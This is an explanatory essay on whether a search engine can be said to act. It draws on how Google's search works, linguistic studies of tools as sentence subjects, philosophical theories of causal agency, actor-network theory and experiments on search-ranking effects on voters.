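# Can a search engine act? Tools, their users and the criteria for agency

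## What does it mean to say that a search engine does nothing by itself?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* uses the media scholar Alexander Halavais's definition of a search engine: "an information retrieval system that allows for keyword searches of distributed digital text". Philosophers call the capacity to act agency. People who doubt that a search engine achieves anything often argue that it has no agency and a human being has to work it, so whatever gets done is the human being's doing. This argument depends on a notion of acting that linguists, philosophers, theorists of living systems and computer scientists define in quite different ways.

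For example, a woman types "pharmacy open now" into her phone late at night. The search engine lists three pharmacies. She walks to the first and buys medicine.

### From the crawl to the list

The woman's side has only two steps, typing the query and getting the list. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages on the other side: crawling, indexing and serving. Serving covers matching, ranking and display.

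Crawling comes first because the web has no central register of pages. Programs called crawlers have to find them, mostly by following links from known pages and partly from lists that site owners submit. An algorithm determines which sites the crawler visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. If a site's server starts returning errors, the crawler slows down. The crawler also runs each page's code in a recent version of the Chrome browser, because many pages don't show their content until the code has run.

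Indexing makes the fetched pages searchable. Software analyses the text, titles, images and video, groups pages with similar content, and picks one page to represent each group. It also notes details such as the page's language and the country it concerns, then stores the results for some pages, but not all, in a large database called the index. Shop owners can also supply information themselves. Google advises businesses to enter their address, type of business and opening hours, including special hours. Somebody at each of the three pharmacies had probably done this long before the woman needed the information.

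Matching begins when the query arrives. The notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describe how Nayak demonstrated it to James Allan, an expert witness in the government's antitrust case over Google's search business. Nayak typed "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging window. The software had expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" and allowed for the spelling "Allen".

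Then comes the ranker, the part of the engine that takes the query and the candidate pages and puts the pages in order. Google's ranker draws on more than 100 raw measurements, which its engineers call signals. Nayak described each top-level signal as a linear combination of the logarithms of raw ones. In symbols, with raw signals *r* and weights *w*:

*S* = *w*₁ log *r*₁ + *w*₂ log *r*₂ + …

Because of the logarithm, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount to *S* whether the signal was small or large. A single score that combines the signals then determines the page's rank among the web links. Google ranks nearby businesses separately, based mainly on relevance, distance and prominence. Prominence is how well known a place is, judged partly by its reviews and the websites that link to it.

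The last step is display, which also varies with the query. According to Google's guide, a search for "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local results and no images, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up images and no local results. "Pharmacy open now" is clearly a local query, like "bicycle repair shops".

Crawling and indexing go on whether or not anybody is searching, and so does some of the scoring. Hyung-Jin Kim, another Google engineer, explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) that a page's quality score is largely static and has more to do with the site than with the query, whereas the engine computes query-based signals only when a query comes in. If the woman had put her phone away, the pharmacies' pages would still have been in the index, but the engine would not have produced the list of three.

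Still, the crawler depends partly on users. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its opinion on remedies in the antitrust case, found that Google uses data from users at every stage, including when it chooses which pages to crawl and how often. The crawler can run without a current query, but which pages it visits depends a good deal on what people searched for earlier.

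### Fixed and click-trained rankers

Engines also differ in what happens after the list appears. A fixed ranker follows a rule that stays the same until engineers change it. According to Nayak, Google's traditional approach was in the style of Okapi BM25. This formula scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the page's length. The same query over the same pages will give the same order tomorrow, however many people click on the results in the meantime.

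Users' clicks automatically adjust a ranker that is trained on them. *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) describes the live version of this method. The system updates its model with clicks as they come in and uses the updated model for later searches, so learning continues from one session to the next. However, *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021), a thesis on learning from clicks, describes training on data labelled by human annotators as the industry standard.

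Suppose the woman taps the first pharmacy on her list. With a fixed ranker, her tap doesn't change anyone else's results. A ranker trained on clicks may count the tap in that pharmacy's favour, and may place it more firmly first for the next person who searches nearby. But she may have tapped it *because* it was first. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) name three distortions of this kind in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*. Users tend to click higher results, can click only what the engine shows them, and trust the top results more. Google met the problem early. In the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, Nayak recalled a signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often users clicked it. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet the signal would have reinforced their order. An engineer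 then produced a version that took position into account.

Google's engineers describe its search engine as a mixture of signals drawn from users' clicks and signals set by hand. The Navboost signal counts how often users clicked each page for a query over the most recent 13 months, broken down by location and device type. But Kim said that engineers hand-craft almost every signal so that they know what to fix if something breaks. Nayak added that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better experience. The phrase "by itself" therefore fits the click counts, which change the order of results without an engineer deciding on the change, better than the hand-set thresholds, which stay the same until someone changes them.

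When Nayak spoke, Google was already rethinking its search system around large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The pharmacy example leaves out that development. Its engine only returns a list of results, and the argument is about engines of that kind.

### The argument in premises

The argument has no canonical statement and no particular author. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

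1. Only an agent can achieve something practical.
2. A search engine has no agency.
3. A search engine depends on a human being, who has to ask the question and then use the answer.
4. So a search engine achieves nothing practical.

The reasoning is somewhat persuasive when applied to the example. Displaying three names on a screen does not by itself relieve anyone's symptoms. The woman had the need, chose the search terms, picked a pharmacy, walked there and paid.

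The first two premises already entail the conclusion, so the third, that the engine depends on a user, is logically unnecessary. Yet it gives the argument most of its appeal, and it could support the conclusion in two ways. It may support the second premise by giving a reason why the engine has no agency, namely that it needs a user. This assumes that nothing that needs a human user can have agency. Or it may support the conclusion directly, without any claim about agency, on the assumption that whatever needs a human to finish the job has achieved nothing practical. People usually give the argument without stating either assumption, and neither is obviously true.

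The argument also combines three claims: that a search engine does not act, that it achieves nothing practical, and that its dependence on people is the reason. A person can hold one of these without the others. Hardly anyone would say that the street lamps on the woman's route act, but they lit her way, and somebody who counts that as a practical achievement accepts the first claim about lamps and denies the second. A critic who believes that search engines do not act because they want nothing would say the same of an engine that ran for years without a single user, so dependence on people cannot be the critic's reason.

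Dependence looks like the weakest of the three. A pharmacist also waits for somebody to ask, and the medicine helps only if the customer takes it, yet no one infers that the pharmacist does nothing. The search engine may well differ from the pharmacist, but not in needing someone to ask and someone to use the answer. Both "depends" and "practical" have several senses, and the choice among them will matter a great deal.

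### Two published relatives

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have defended something close to the second premise. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) replies to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan distinguishes three ways of framing AI, as competitor, collaborator and tool, and defends the last. On this view the person is the "agentic subject", who uses an AI tool to act on some object and reach an outcome set by their own goals. Margaryan holds that being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, keeping one's own conduct on course) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and deeds), and that machines are not currently capable of these.

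This account fits the woman and her phone well. But the essay states its four marks of agency without arguing for them, and together they require the abilities of a reflective person. A cat stalking a bird would struggle to meet the last one. Margaryan does not claim that tools achieve nothing, and also warns of dependence in the opposite direction, where people come to rely too heavily on their tools.

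In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rehak objects to saying that AI systems "act" or "decide", because these verbs assume agency where there is only behaviour. For Rehak, agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and that any variation in their output comes from random parameters built in by developers. If a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it, which Rehak takes as a further sign that it is a tool. Rehak also raises the political concern that talk of independent machine agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy the systems.

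Rehak mentions search engines only in passing, as a place where people use AI indirectly, but the same reasoning applies to them. Engineers gave the pharmacy engine its purpose, and the woman gave it the query. A ranker trained on clicks is a slightly harder case, since no engineer chose tonight's order of pharmacies. Rehak could answer that engineers chose to train it on clicks, and that the order follows from their design. That fairly explains where the purpose came from, but it leaves open whether a purpose that came from outside can ever become a system's own. The verbs Rehak objects to are also hard to avoid. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on search engines opens by attributing to them "decisions" about what people get to see.

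Both texts are about AI in general, and neither concludes that tools achieve nothing practical. Margaryan points to missing mental capacities and Rehak chiefly to the fact that the system's purposes come from outside it, whereas the popular argument about search engines is that they need a user. An automatic sprinkler illustrates the difference between the last two reasons, because its purpose comes entirely from its makers but it runs without anyone asking it to. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools and agents in AI in 2012, before either text appeared.

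### Three grades of doing

"Does nothing" is too strong if it means that the engine brings about no change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes being active from acting. When fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log passive. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird are active too, but they also act, in a sense that does not fit the fire. Human beings also do things intentionally, such as going to the store or knitting a sweater, and a tradition that goes back at least to Plato and Aristotle treats these doings as expressions of reason. By contrast, the entry cites one reading of the *Daode Jing*, the Chinese classic, on which the highest forms of human agency lie in some sense beyond reason.

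The woman's walk to the pharmacy is almost the encyclopedia's own example of the third grade. The engine reaches at least the first, since it changed what was on her screen, so anyone who says it does nothing must mean that it does nothing of the second or third kind. The third looks far out of reach for a program that sorts pages by score. The open question is mostly about the second, and whether the engine has more in common with the ants or with the fire. The encyclopedia contrasts "certain organisms" with "non-living things", which would put the engine with the fire, but the entry is introducing its subject there and doesn't argue that being alive makes the difference.

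Four terms distinguish the grades. *Activity* is any producing of change by a thing, with or without an aim, so both fire and a search engine have it. *Action* is what an agent does, as opposed to what merely happens to it or in it, though theories disagree about what makes the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an *agent*, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act; "agency" can mean either that capacity or its exercise. (In law, an agent is someone with authority to act on another's behalf, such as an estate agent.) An *instrument* is a thing that someone uses to bring about a result. The engine was the woman's instrument that night, but the definitions alone do not settle whether this stops it from being an agent. A horse, for example, acts even when a rider is using it to get somewhere.

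Agency is a capacity, so an agent need not be exercising it all the time. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), Ferrero distinguishes being an agent as a kind of thing from playing the role of agent on a given occasion. If somebody grabs my arm and moves it, I am not the agent of that movement, though I am still an agent. I also remain an agent while asleep or unconscious. Idleness therefore doesn't prove that a search engine cannot act, although people sometimes argue that it does because the serving side sits idle until a query comes in.

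## Does ordinary language let a tool be the one that acts?

Rehak objects to saying that AI systems "decide", but English speakers also use verbs of doing for much simpler objects. They say "The key opened the door" without thinking that keys have desires. Linguists have argued about such sentences since the 1960s, because the subject of a verb of doing normally names the doer, and here it names a tool.

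Perhaps the key is still only a tool, and "the key opened the door" is short for "somebody opened the door with the key". "The engine found the pharmacy" would then be short for "the woman found the pharmacy with the engine", which would fit the view that the engine does nothing. Or perhaps speakers do give some tools the role of doer.

### Fillmore's key and Levin's pitchfork

The linguist Charles Fillmore argued in 1968 that the key is still an instrument. Fillmore worked with semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in the event a sentence describes. Alexiadou and Schäfer, in *Instrument Subjects Are Agents or Causers*, restate the argument with two sentences:

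- The janitor opened the door with a key.
- The key opened the door.

Both sentences can describe the same event. The key is clearly an instrument in the sentence that mentions the janitor, and leaving the janitor out doesn't change what happened at the door. Fillmore concluded that the key must be an instrument in the shorter sentence too.

That cannot be the whole story, because many instruments cannot become the subject when the speaker leaves out the person using them. In an example from the linguist Beth Levin, John can load a truck with a crane or with a pitchfork. "The crane loaded the truck" is fine, but "the pitchfork loaded the truck" is not. Similarly, Sheila can extract the square root of 1369 with a pocket calculator or with pencil and paper. English speakers accept "the pocket calculator extracted the square root of 1369" but reject the same sentence about the pencil. Alexiadou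 and Schäfer draw on Schlesinger's *Instruments as agents* (1989) for the calculator and pencil example.

Conversely, some inanimate subjects are not instruments. Grimm points out in *The Bounds of Subjecthood* that the wind in "The wind opened the door" is not an instrument, since nobody opens a door "with the wind". Part of the trouble may be how linguists of Fillmore's time defined the roles. In *Figure and Ground in Argument Structure*, DeLancey (2001) complains that almost anything can fit prose definitions such as "perceived instigator of the action" for one role and "force or object causally involved in the action or state" for another. A crane loading a truck could plausibly fit both.

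### Causers and grammatical agents

Alexiadou and Schäfer deny that the key is an instrument when it is the subject. They argue that a tool can be a subject either as a *causer* or as an *agent*. Their "agent" is a grammatical term that does not imply being human, alive or intentional, so "grammatical agent" is a safer name.

A causer takes part in an event without constant human control. Storms and winds are the typical causers, but some instruments behave like them once somebody has set them going. A doctor may cure a patient with a scalpel or with camomile, but "the camomile cured the patient" is fine while "the scalpel cured the patient" is odd. This is because the doctor guides the scalpel throughout, whereas the camomile works on its own once given. Alexiadou and Schäfer treat the need for somebody to give the camomile as a fact about the world that makes no difference to the structure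 of the sentence. Machines such as cranes also make good causers, since they can run without somebody controlling them at every moment.

Whether a tool can be described as the one that acts depends on the rest of the sentence. "The axe broke the window" sounds strange alone, but "the axe fell off the shelf and broke the window" is fine. "The ball broke the window" needs no added context, because people picture a ball in flight but an axe in somebody's hands.

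The key needs a different explanation, because it does nothing after the janitor lets go. Alexiadou and Schäfer call it an agent because some property of the key, presumably its shape, "grounds" the opening of the door, meaning that the door opens because the key has that property. "This knife cuts the melon easily" works the same way. But a fork makes little difference to whether somebody eats spaghetti, and "this fork ate spaghetti" is bad English.

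In their formal version, the subject *x* stands in a relation *R* to the event *e* that the rest of the sentence describes:

- *R*(Causer): *x* names the event that causes *e*.
- *R*(Agent): *x*, or a property of *x*, grounds the coming about of *e*.

Machines can qualify under either relation. A crane, for example, runs by itself for a while and, like every machine, has a job. Alexiadou and Schäfer prefer to class the pocket calculator as a grammatical agent because people build calculators to do jobs such as extracting square roots.

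### Three tests, and how far to trust them

One test uses contrastive focus, the stress a speaker puts on a word to rule out alternatives. The speakers Alexiadou and Schäfer consulted found "the key opened the door" slightly odd without special stress. It improves as "*this* key opened the door", which suggests that the other keys on the ring would have failed. Stressing "opened" or "this door" also helps, but stress does not improve "the rag cleaned the table". Alexiadou and Schäfer infer that stress brings out an existing dependence on the tool's own properties but cannot create one.

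The other two tests separate causers from agents. English allows "the window broke from the explosion" but not "the window broke from John", so this kind of "from" phrase accepts causers and excludes agents. The Greek passive has the opposite restriction. It can express "my hair was dried by the hairdresser" but not "the clothes were dried by the sun".

| Subject | "From" phrase in English | "By" phrase in the Greek passive | Role |
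|---|---|---|---|
| A person | bad: "the window broke from John" | good: "by the hairdresser" | agent |
| A storm | good: "the window broke from the storm" | bad: "by the storm" | causer |
| A falling axe | good: "the window broke from the falling axe" | bad: "by the fall of the axe" | causer |
| This key | bad: "the door opened from this key" | good: "by this key" | agent |

On these tests, a key is in the same group as hairdressers, and a falling axe is in the same group as storms. Machines can belong to either group. "The air quality improved from the humidifier" is good English, which makes the humidifier a causer, and a passive sentence saying that a room was dried by the air conditioning is unacceptable in Greek. But "by the electronic key" is acceptable in a Greek passive.

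These judgements are subtle, as Alexiadou and Schäfer warn. Most of the bad sentences are less acceptable rather than clearly ungrammatical, and speakers differ in how well they can fit a subject to one of the two roles. The evidence also comes from very few people. Two colleagues judged the English sentences, three judged the Dutch ones, and Alexiadou and Schäfer judged the Greek and German ones themselves. Earlier linguists had reported that Dutch speakers reject "the stone broke the window", but the three Dutch speakers here accepted a version of it with only slight hesitation.

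Grimm explains many of the same facts without two separate roles. Grimm calls a thing *potent*, a term from the linguist Wallace Chafe, if it "has, or is conceived to have, its own internal power". Moving dirt from one place to another takes sustained activity, so the subject must be potent, as a crane is and a shovel is not. Hitting requires only motion, which is why "the stick hit the horse" is acceptable. A bullet in flight can kill a president because it has kinetic energy, but it cannot murder one, because murder also requires a will. Grimm and de Marneffe (2008) compared this account with naturally occurring sentences and found that they generally supported it.

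The key is a hard case for Grimm because it has no power of its own. Grimm requires only that a thing be potent in a sense relevant to the verb. Having the right shape might count, but then "internal power" would mean very little. The two accounts agree about cranes, though, and a search engine is more like a crane than a key.

### Dowty's list of agent-like properties

David Dowty, another linguist, gave up on roles with sharp boundaries. In 1991 Dowty proposed that being an agent is a matter of degree and depends on a cluster of properties, which Levin (2019), in *On Dowty’s ‘Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection’*, sets out:

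- taking part in the event voluntarily
- being sentient, or perceiving
- causing an event, or a change of state in another participant
- moving relative to another participant
- existing independently of the event (Dowty put this one in brackets, unsure whether it belonged).

A matching list describes the patient, the participant that undergoes the event, with properties such as changing state and being causally affected. Of the two participants of a verb like "open", the one with more agent-like properties becomes the subject. The subject of "assassinate" has all the agent-like properties. An instrument typically causes something and moves, but is not sentient. The key therefore has fewer agent-like properties than the janitor but more than the door, so it can be the subject when nobody mentions the janitor.

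Only what the verb's meaning implies about its subject counts. Dowty also thought that sentience comes in degrees, and mentioned computers and intelligent animals as examples. Later linguists have criticised Dowty's list of properties. Volition presupposes sentience, for example, so the properties are not independent of each other. Several critics also argue that causation matters more than the other properties and that simply counting properties is a mistake. If they are right, a tool that causes something has the most important qualification for being a subject, although it has neither volition nor sentience.

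### What Italian speakers attribute to tools

Evidence about such sentences can come from linguists' own intuitions or from asking other people. Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025), in *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, wrote 39 pairs of Italian sentences in which a tool appears once after "with" and once as the subject, as in "the fisherman caught the fish with a net" and "the net caught the fish". One pair is close to the search engine case: "the searcher found the treasure with the metal detector" and "the metal detector found the treasure".

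The raters were 93 native speakers of Italian. For each highlighted word they moved sliders from "not at all" (0) to "completely" (100) to answer five questions: how far the person or thing chose to take part, was aware of taking part, caused a change, was itself changed, and depended on the event for its existence. About half of the raters compared people with tools as subjects. The others judged tools after "with" and the things acted on, such as the fish. The average ratings, rounded, were:

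| Property | Person as subject | Tool as subject | Tool after "with" | Thing acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to take part | 81 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Was aware of taking part | 85 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Caused a change | 85 | 82 | 67 | 55 |
| Was changed | 36 | 26 | 30 | 70 |
| Existence depended on the event | 43 | 47 | 49 | 47 |

Tools in subject position scored about the same as people on causing a change, with a three-point gap that was not statistically significant. Being the subject did not raise their scores on choice or awareness, which stayed near the bottom of the scale. The question about existence did not distinguish any of the four. Suozzi and colleagues left out Dowty's movement property because they thought all their sentences implied movement.

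They conclude that the impression of causing depends partly on grammatical position, since tools scored 82 as subjects and only 67 after "with". That comparison is weaker than it looks, because different people gave the two ratings and answered different questions. The group judging subjects rated how much the net changed *the fish*. The other group also had to rate the fish, and asking how much a fish changed itself makes no sense, so the researchers asked that group about causing a change "in the sentence". Some of the 15-point difference may come from this wording. The comparison between people and tools as subjects is sounder, because the same raters answered the same questions about both.

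A pilot study with ten speakers had already removed any sentence with a tool as subject that fewer than six of them found acceptable. The ratings therefore cover only tools that already sound natural as subjects. In Italian, "the shovel removed the snow" and "the axe cut down the tree" both passed the pilot, although English-speaking linguists reject very similar sentences.

### The engine, the pages and the mouse

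Like the sentence about the calculator, "The engine found the pharmacy" sounds natural without special stress. Finding things is a search engine's job, and the list the woman got depended on that engine's index and ranker, so the engine fits Alexiadou and Schäfer's description of a grammatical agent. It also fits their description of a causer. The woman had to type the query, as the doctor had to give the camomile, but nobody controlled the search after that.

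The focus test supports the agent reading, because "*this* engine found the pharmacy" makes sense when another engine has missed it. The "from" test doesn't apply directly, because "find" has no use like "the window broke", and nobody says "the pharmacy found". With a verb that does have such a use, "the results improved from the new ranker" seems about as good as the sentence about the humidifier, and that would make the ranker a causer. The English passive doesn't settle the question, because English, unlike Greek, allows clothes to be "dried by the sun". A Greek speaker would have to say whether the engine belongs with the electronic key or with the air conditioning.

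Dowty's list fits this sentence less well. Finding a pharmacy doesn't change the pharmacy, and the engine doesn't move towards it. When the woman finds a pharmacy, she perceives or learns something, and that seems to qualify her as the subject of "find". Either the verb attributes a thin kind of perception to engines and metal detectors, which Dowty's remark about computers would allow, or people use "find" of machines to mean only that they turned something up. The Italian ratings favour the weaker meaning, but they are averages over all the pairs and give no separate result for the metal detector.

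"The engine ranked the pages" is an easier case. The engine brings about the ranking, even if the pages themselves stay the same, and the ranking is clearly grounded in a property of the engine, since different weights in the ranker would have produced a different order. The sentence is equally good whether the ranker is fixed or trained on clicks, so English grammar doesn't distinguish the two here, though someone might think the click-trained ranker is closer to being an agent.

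Suppose the woman had been at a desk, clicking on the search button with a mouse. "The mouse found the pharmacy" is a bad sentence about the device. Her hand controlled the mouse the whole time, so it is not a causer. Nothing about the mouse affected which pharmacies came up (a trackpad would have given the same list), so it isn't a grammatical agent either. Even with stress on the first word, "*this* mouse found the pharmacy" is as bad as the sentence about the rag. But "this mouse moves the cursor smoothly" is good English, because the smoothness depends on the mouse. Similarly, we can say that a chisel cut sandalwood, but not that it cut the sandalwood into a statuette.

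Both the engine and the mouse needed the woman to use them, but only the engine makes a good subject of "found the pharmacy". The mouse does not, because she controlled it constantly and it was irrelevant to the result. Ordinary English therefore does not support the argument that the engine does nothing because it needs a user.

### From grammar to aims

These sentences are good evidence that speakers treat some machines, such as the crane and the calculator, as doers, but don't treat the pitchfork or the pencil that way. Fillmore's argument doesn't explain this difference, so "the engine found the pharmacy" probably isn't just short for a sentence about the woman.

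The grammar of "found" doesn't show that the engine has aims. A key can be a grammatical agent too, so the same reasoning would give keys aims. Verbs that imply intention don't settle the question either. They do exclude some tools, since a bullet can kill but not murder, and a conductor's baton can jerk but not conduct a symphony. But in ordinary English an engine can "search for" a pharmacy, and searching for something normally involves wanting to find it. The dispute is over whether people mean this literally of an engine, and we can't settle that by showing that the sentence is acceptable English.

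Languages also differ in which things they allow as subjects. In Jacaltec, a Mayan language of Guatemala that Alexiadou and Schäfer discuss, the subject of a transitive verb has to be animate. A speaker cannot say that the wind closed the door, only that the door closed "by wind". English allows the first sentence, though the event is the same. DeLancey holds that semantic roles are categories of language, so a theory of them should not include a classification of relations in the world that no language reflects. Schlesinger goes further and doubts that the roles reflect a universal way of perceiving events. Grammar also leaves open whether everything that causes a change is an agent, as some philosophers hold.

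Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another and to things, varying with the observer and the situation, and never a property inside an individual. They point to languages with ergative marking, in which "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" gets a different ending or particle from "the boy" in "the boy fell". In Samoan, such marking can give clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. If they are right, speakers' habits matter much more, because the way people talk about search engines is evidence about agency itself. It still wouldn't be evidence of aims, at least if the Italian raters are typical, since they readily credited tools with causing a change but hardly at all with choosing to.

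## Is causing a change enough to make a thing an agent?

The Italian raters readily said that tools cause changes but hardly ever said that tools choose to. Some philosophers and sociologists think that causing a change is enough to make a thing an agent. If they are right, the premise that a search engine has no agency is false, whether or not the engine wants anything.

### Acid and zinc

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, describe an agent as something or someone that makes things happen, which means exercising a power to cause events of some kind. Beavers that build dams are agents in this sense, and so is oxygen when it rusts iron. In one of their examples, a man drops a lump of zinc into acid. The man can choose whether to drop it, and can choose for a reason. The acid can't choose whether to dissolve the zinc, but Alvarez and Hyman think that exercising its power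 to do so is enough to make it an agent. On their view, the man and the acid are different kinds of agent, and intentional agency is only one kind of agency.

Alvarez and Hyman also reject the common idea that an action is an event its agent causes. Suppose the woman in the pharmacy example raises her arm, and she causes that action. If her causing it is a further action, she must have caused that one too, and so on without end. If it isn't, we need an explanation of why some causings are actions and others are not, and Alvarez and Hyman find no good one. They conclude that agents cause the *results* of their actions. The result here is that her arm goes up, and her action is the causing of that result. In the same way, the engine's action would be its causing three names to appear on her screen.

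Hyman's *Three Fallacies about Action* extends the view to artificial things, such as synthetic detergent. It also treats "agent" and "patient" as roles that a thing has in relation to a particular action. A boxer is the agent of the punches he lands and the patient of the punches he takes. When a guard frogmarches a prisoner, the prisoner is the patient of the guard's pushing and the agent of their own steps. So the engine can be a patient when the woman sends it a query and an agent when it produces the list.

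It is less clear which thing is the agent. A search engine has many parts, unlike the lump of zinc, and Alvarez and Hyman note, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, that it is often hard to identify the exact agent in inanimate cases. Hyman's book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015) offers a model for agents with many parts. Bianchi explains in *On Action and Integration* (2025) that a university has the power to award degrees, though none of its offices, exam boards or professors has that power alone. The university's power depends on its parts working together. Likewise, a ranker cannot list pages that no crawler has fetched, so the whole engine is a better candidate than the ranker for the agent that listed the pharmacies.

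The definition does exclude failing to do something, which Alvarez and Hyman don't count as an action. If a fourth pharmacy was open and the engine failed to list it, the engine did not act in their sense by leaving it out, however much the omission mattered to the pharmacist. They leave open whether letting something happen sometimes amounts to causing it, for instance where somebody had a duty of care.

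### Does a machine only react?

The philosopher Richard Taylor held that inanimate things only ever react. He argued that it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to use its power, not that it lacks the power. In their view, inanimate things and human beings are both agents, even if inanimate things act only when something else causes them to and human beings sometimes act without such a cause. That difference would mean that the two need different kinds of explanation. A search engine that waits for a query fits this description of an inanimate agent well.

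In an older argument, John Locke held that when one ball strikes another, the first merely passes on motion that it received from elsewhere. It loses as much motion as the other gains, so it produces none. Hyman answers that this standard would rule out human action too, since only a miracle could meet it. Human bodies obey the conservation laws of physics just as balls do, so a person who raises an arm adds nothing to the total either.

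Somebody could apply Locke's point to search engines and say that the engine merely passes on what shopkeepers and engineers put into it. This is partly true, since the opening hours on the woman's screen may be the ones the pharmacists typed in. Hyman accepts that some things are transferred rather than produced, as when a bus driver takes children from school to a playing field. But nobody typed in the order of the three pharmacies. The engine computed it that night, and in that respect it produced something.

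Other philosophers attack the distinction between agents and patients. They argue that things in a causal interaction always act on each other, so none of them is *the* agent. When acid dissolves zinc, for example, the zinc also uses up the acid. *In Defense of the Agent and Patient Distinction* replies, with cases from molecular biology and chemistry, that a widespread type of interaction is not symmetrical. Whether the pharmacy case is symmetrical depends on the ranker. The search doesn't change a fixed ranker, but it gives the woman a list she didn't have. If the ranker learns from clicks, her tap may change it too.

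### Speed bumps and hotel keys

Actor-network theory, which the sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon helped to develop, is similarly permissive. It studies how people and things together keep social life going. Latour thought sociologists had paid too little attention to the things. For him, anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor, which we can check by comparing a course of action with and without it. Hammering in a nail is a different activity from trying to do it without a hammer, so the hammer takes part in the action.

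The best-known example is the speed bump. A driver near a school may slow down for a sign to protect the children, or for a bump to protect the car's suspension. FutureLearn, an online education platform, explains in a course text on Latour's ideas that the engineers have delegated a policeman's job to a lump of concrete. Drivers slow down even when the engineers are far away. Brey's *Artifacts as Social Agents* (2005) cites another of Latour's examples, the heavy weight on a hotel key, which gets guests to leave the key at reception before they go out.

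Latour counts the bump as an actor without claiming that it determines what the driver does, because a thing can also allow, encourage, suggest or block an action. The pharmacy search engine easily qualifies too, since without it the woman might have walked to a pharmacy that had closed for the night.

But the result of the test depends on what each thing is compared with. If she had searched at her desk, she might have been unable to press the search button without a pointing device, so the mouse would count as an actor too. Replacing the mouse with a trackpad, though, would not have changed which pharmacies she saw, while replacing the engine with one that had a different index could have sent her to another street.

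Brey doubts that such effects come from the objects alone. Pink baby clothes reinforce a stereotype of girls as sweet and passive, but only in societies where people already associate pink with those traits. Social constructivists conclude that an object's apparent agency comes entirely from how people interpret and use it. Realists reply that the object can still be the "major independent variable", the factor most directly linked to the change. Brey finds both positions, and actor-network theory, unsatisfactory. The same question arises for a search engine, where the influence on people may come from the order of results or from their trust in that order.

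### Search rankings and voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in five experiments with a total of 4,556 undecided voters, reported in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015). Three took place in a laboratory in San Diego, with 102 people each. The fourth had 2,100 participants from across the United States, and the fifth had 2,150 eligible voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. The American participants judged candidates from Australia's 2010 election, whom most of them knew little about.

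Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same web pages. In the four American experiments, which had two candidates, participants were randomly assigned to see top pages that favoured one candidate, the other, or neither. The Indian experiment had three candidates and no neutral group, so participants were randomly assigned to see top pages that favoured one of the three.

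Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased order of search results could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. The percentage is relative, so if 50 people chose the favoured candidate before searching, a 20% shift means that 60 did afterwards. In the American national experiment the shift was 37.1%. Many participants did not notice the bias, and fewer noticed when the researchers put a page favouring the other candidate near the top.

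The studies measured what people said straight after one search, not how they voted. They also did not show that any real search company had biased its results in this way. Still, the participants wanted to learn about the candidates, and none had asked to be pushed towards one. An engine's output can therefore have practical effects that its user did not seek.

Later results are mixed. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning about the bias cut this to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates. But Tim Draws and colleagues, in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), found no such effect. Their participants had mild opinions on debated topics and saw results that were balanced overall,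 and their attitudes changed by similar amounts however biased the ranking was. Exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined. In 2024 Epstein and a colleague again reported shifts, on topics outside elections. The effect is reasonably well supported for little-known candidates, though mostly by Epstein's own group, and is less certain for opinions in general.

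The warnings also bear on Brey's question. They made the shift much smaller by changing what people believed about the order, without changing the order itself. Trust in the ranking therefore seems to account for part of the effect. But some of the shift remained even after the detailed warning, and changing the order removed it, so the order matters too.

These experiments don't settle whether the engine acts. The researchers chose the order in advance and for a purpose. A printed list in the same order might have influenced some people too, and only someone with a very permissive view of agency would call the list an agent. When automatic click counts determine the order, it's possible that nobody intended its effect on readers, but that doesn't give the engine an intention of its own.

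### Degrees of agency

In 2002, the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed a way to separate such cases. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with three levels that apply to people as well as machines. At the lowest level, a thing causes an effect. At the middle level, it could also have behaved differently, and it adjusts what it does to the situation. At the highest level, we explain what it does by purposes or intentions. People don't always act at the highest level, since much of what they do is routine.

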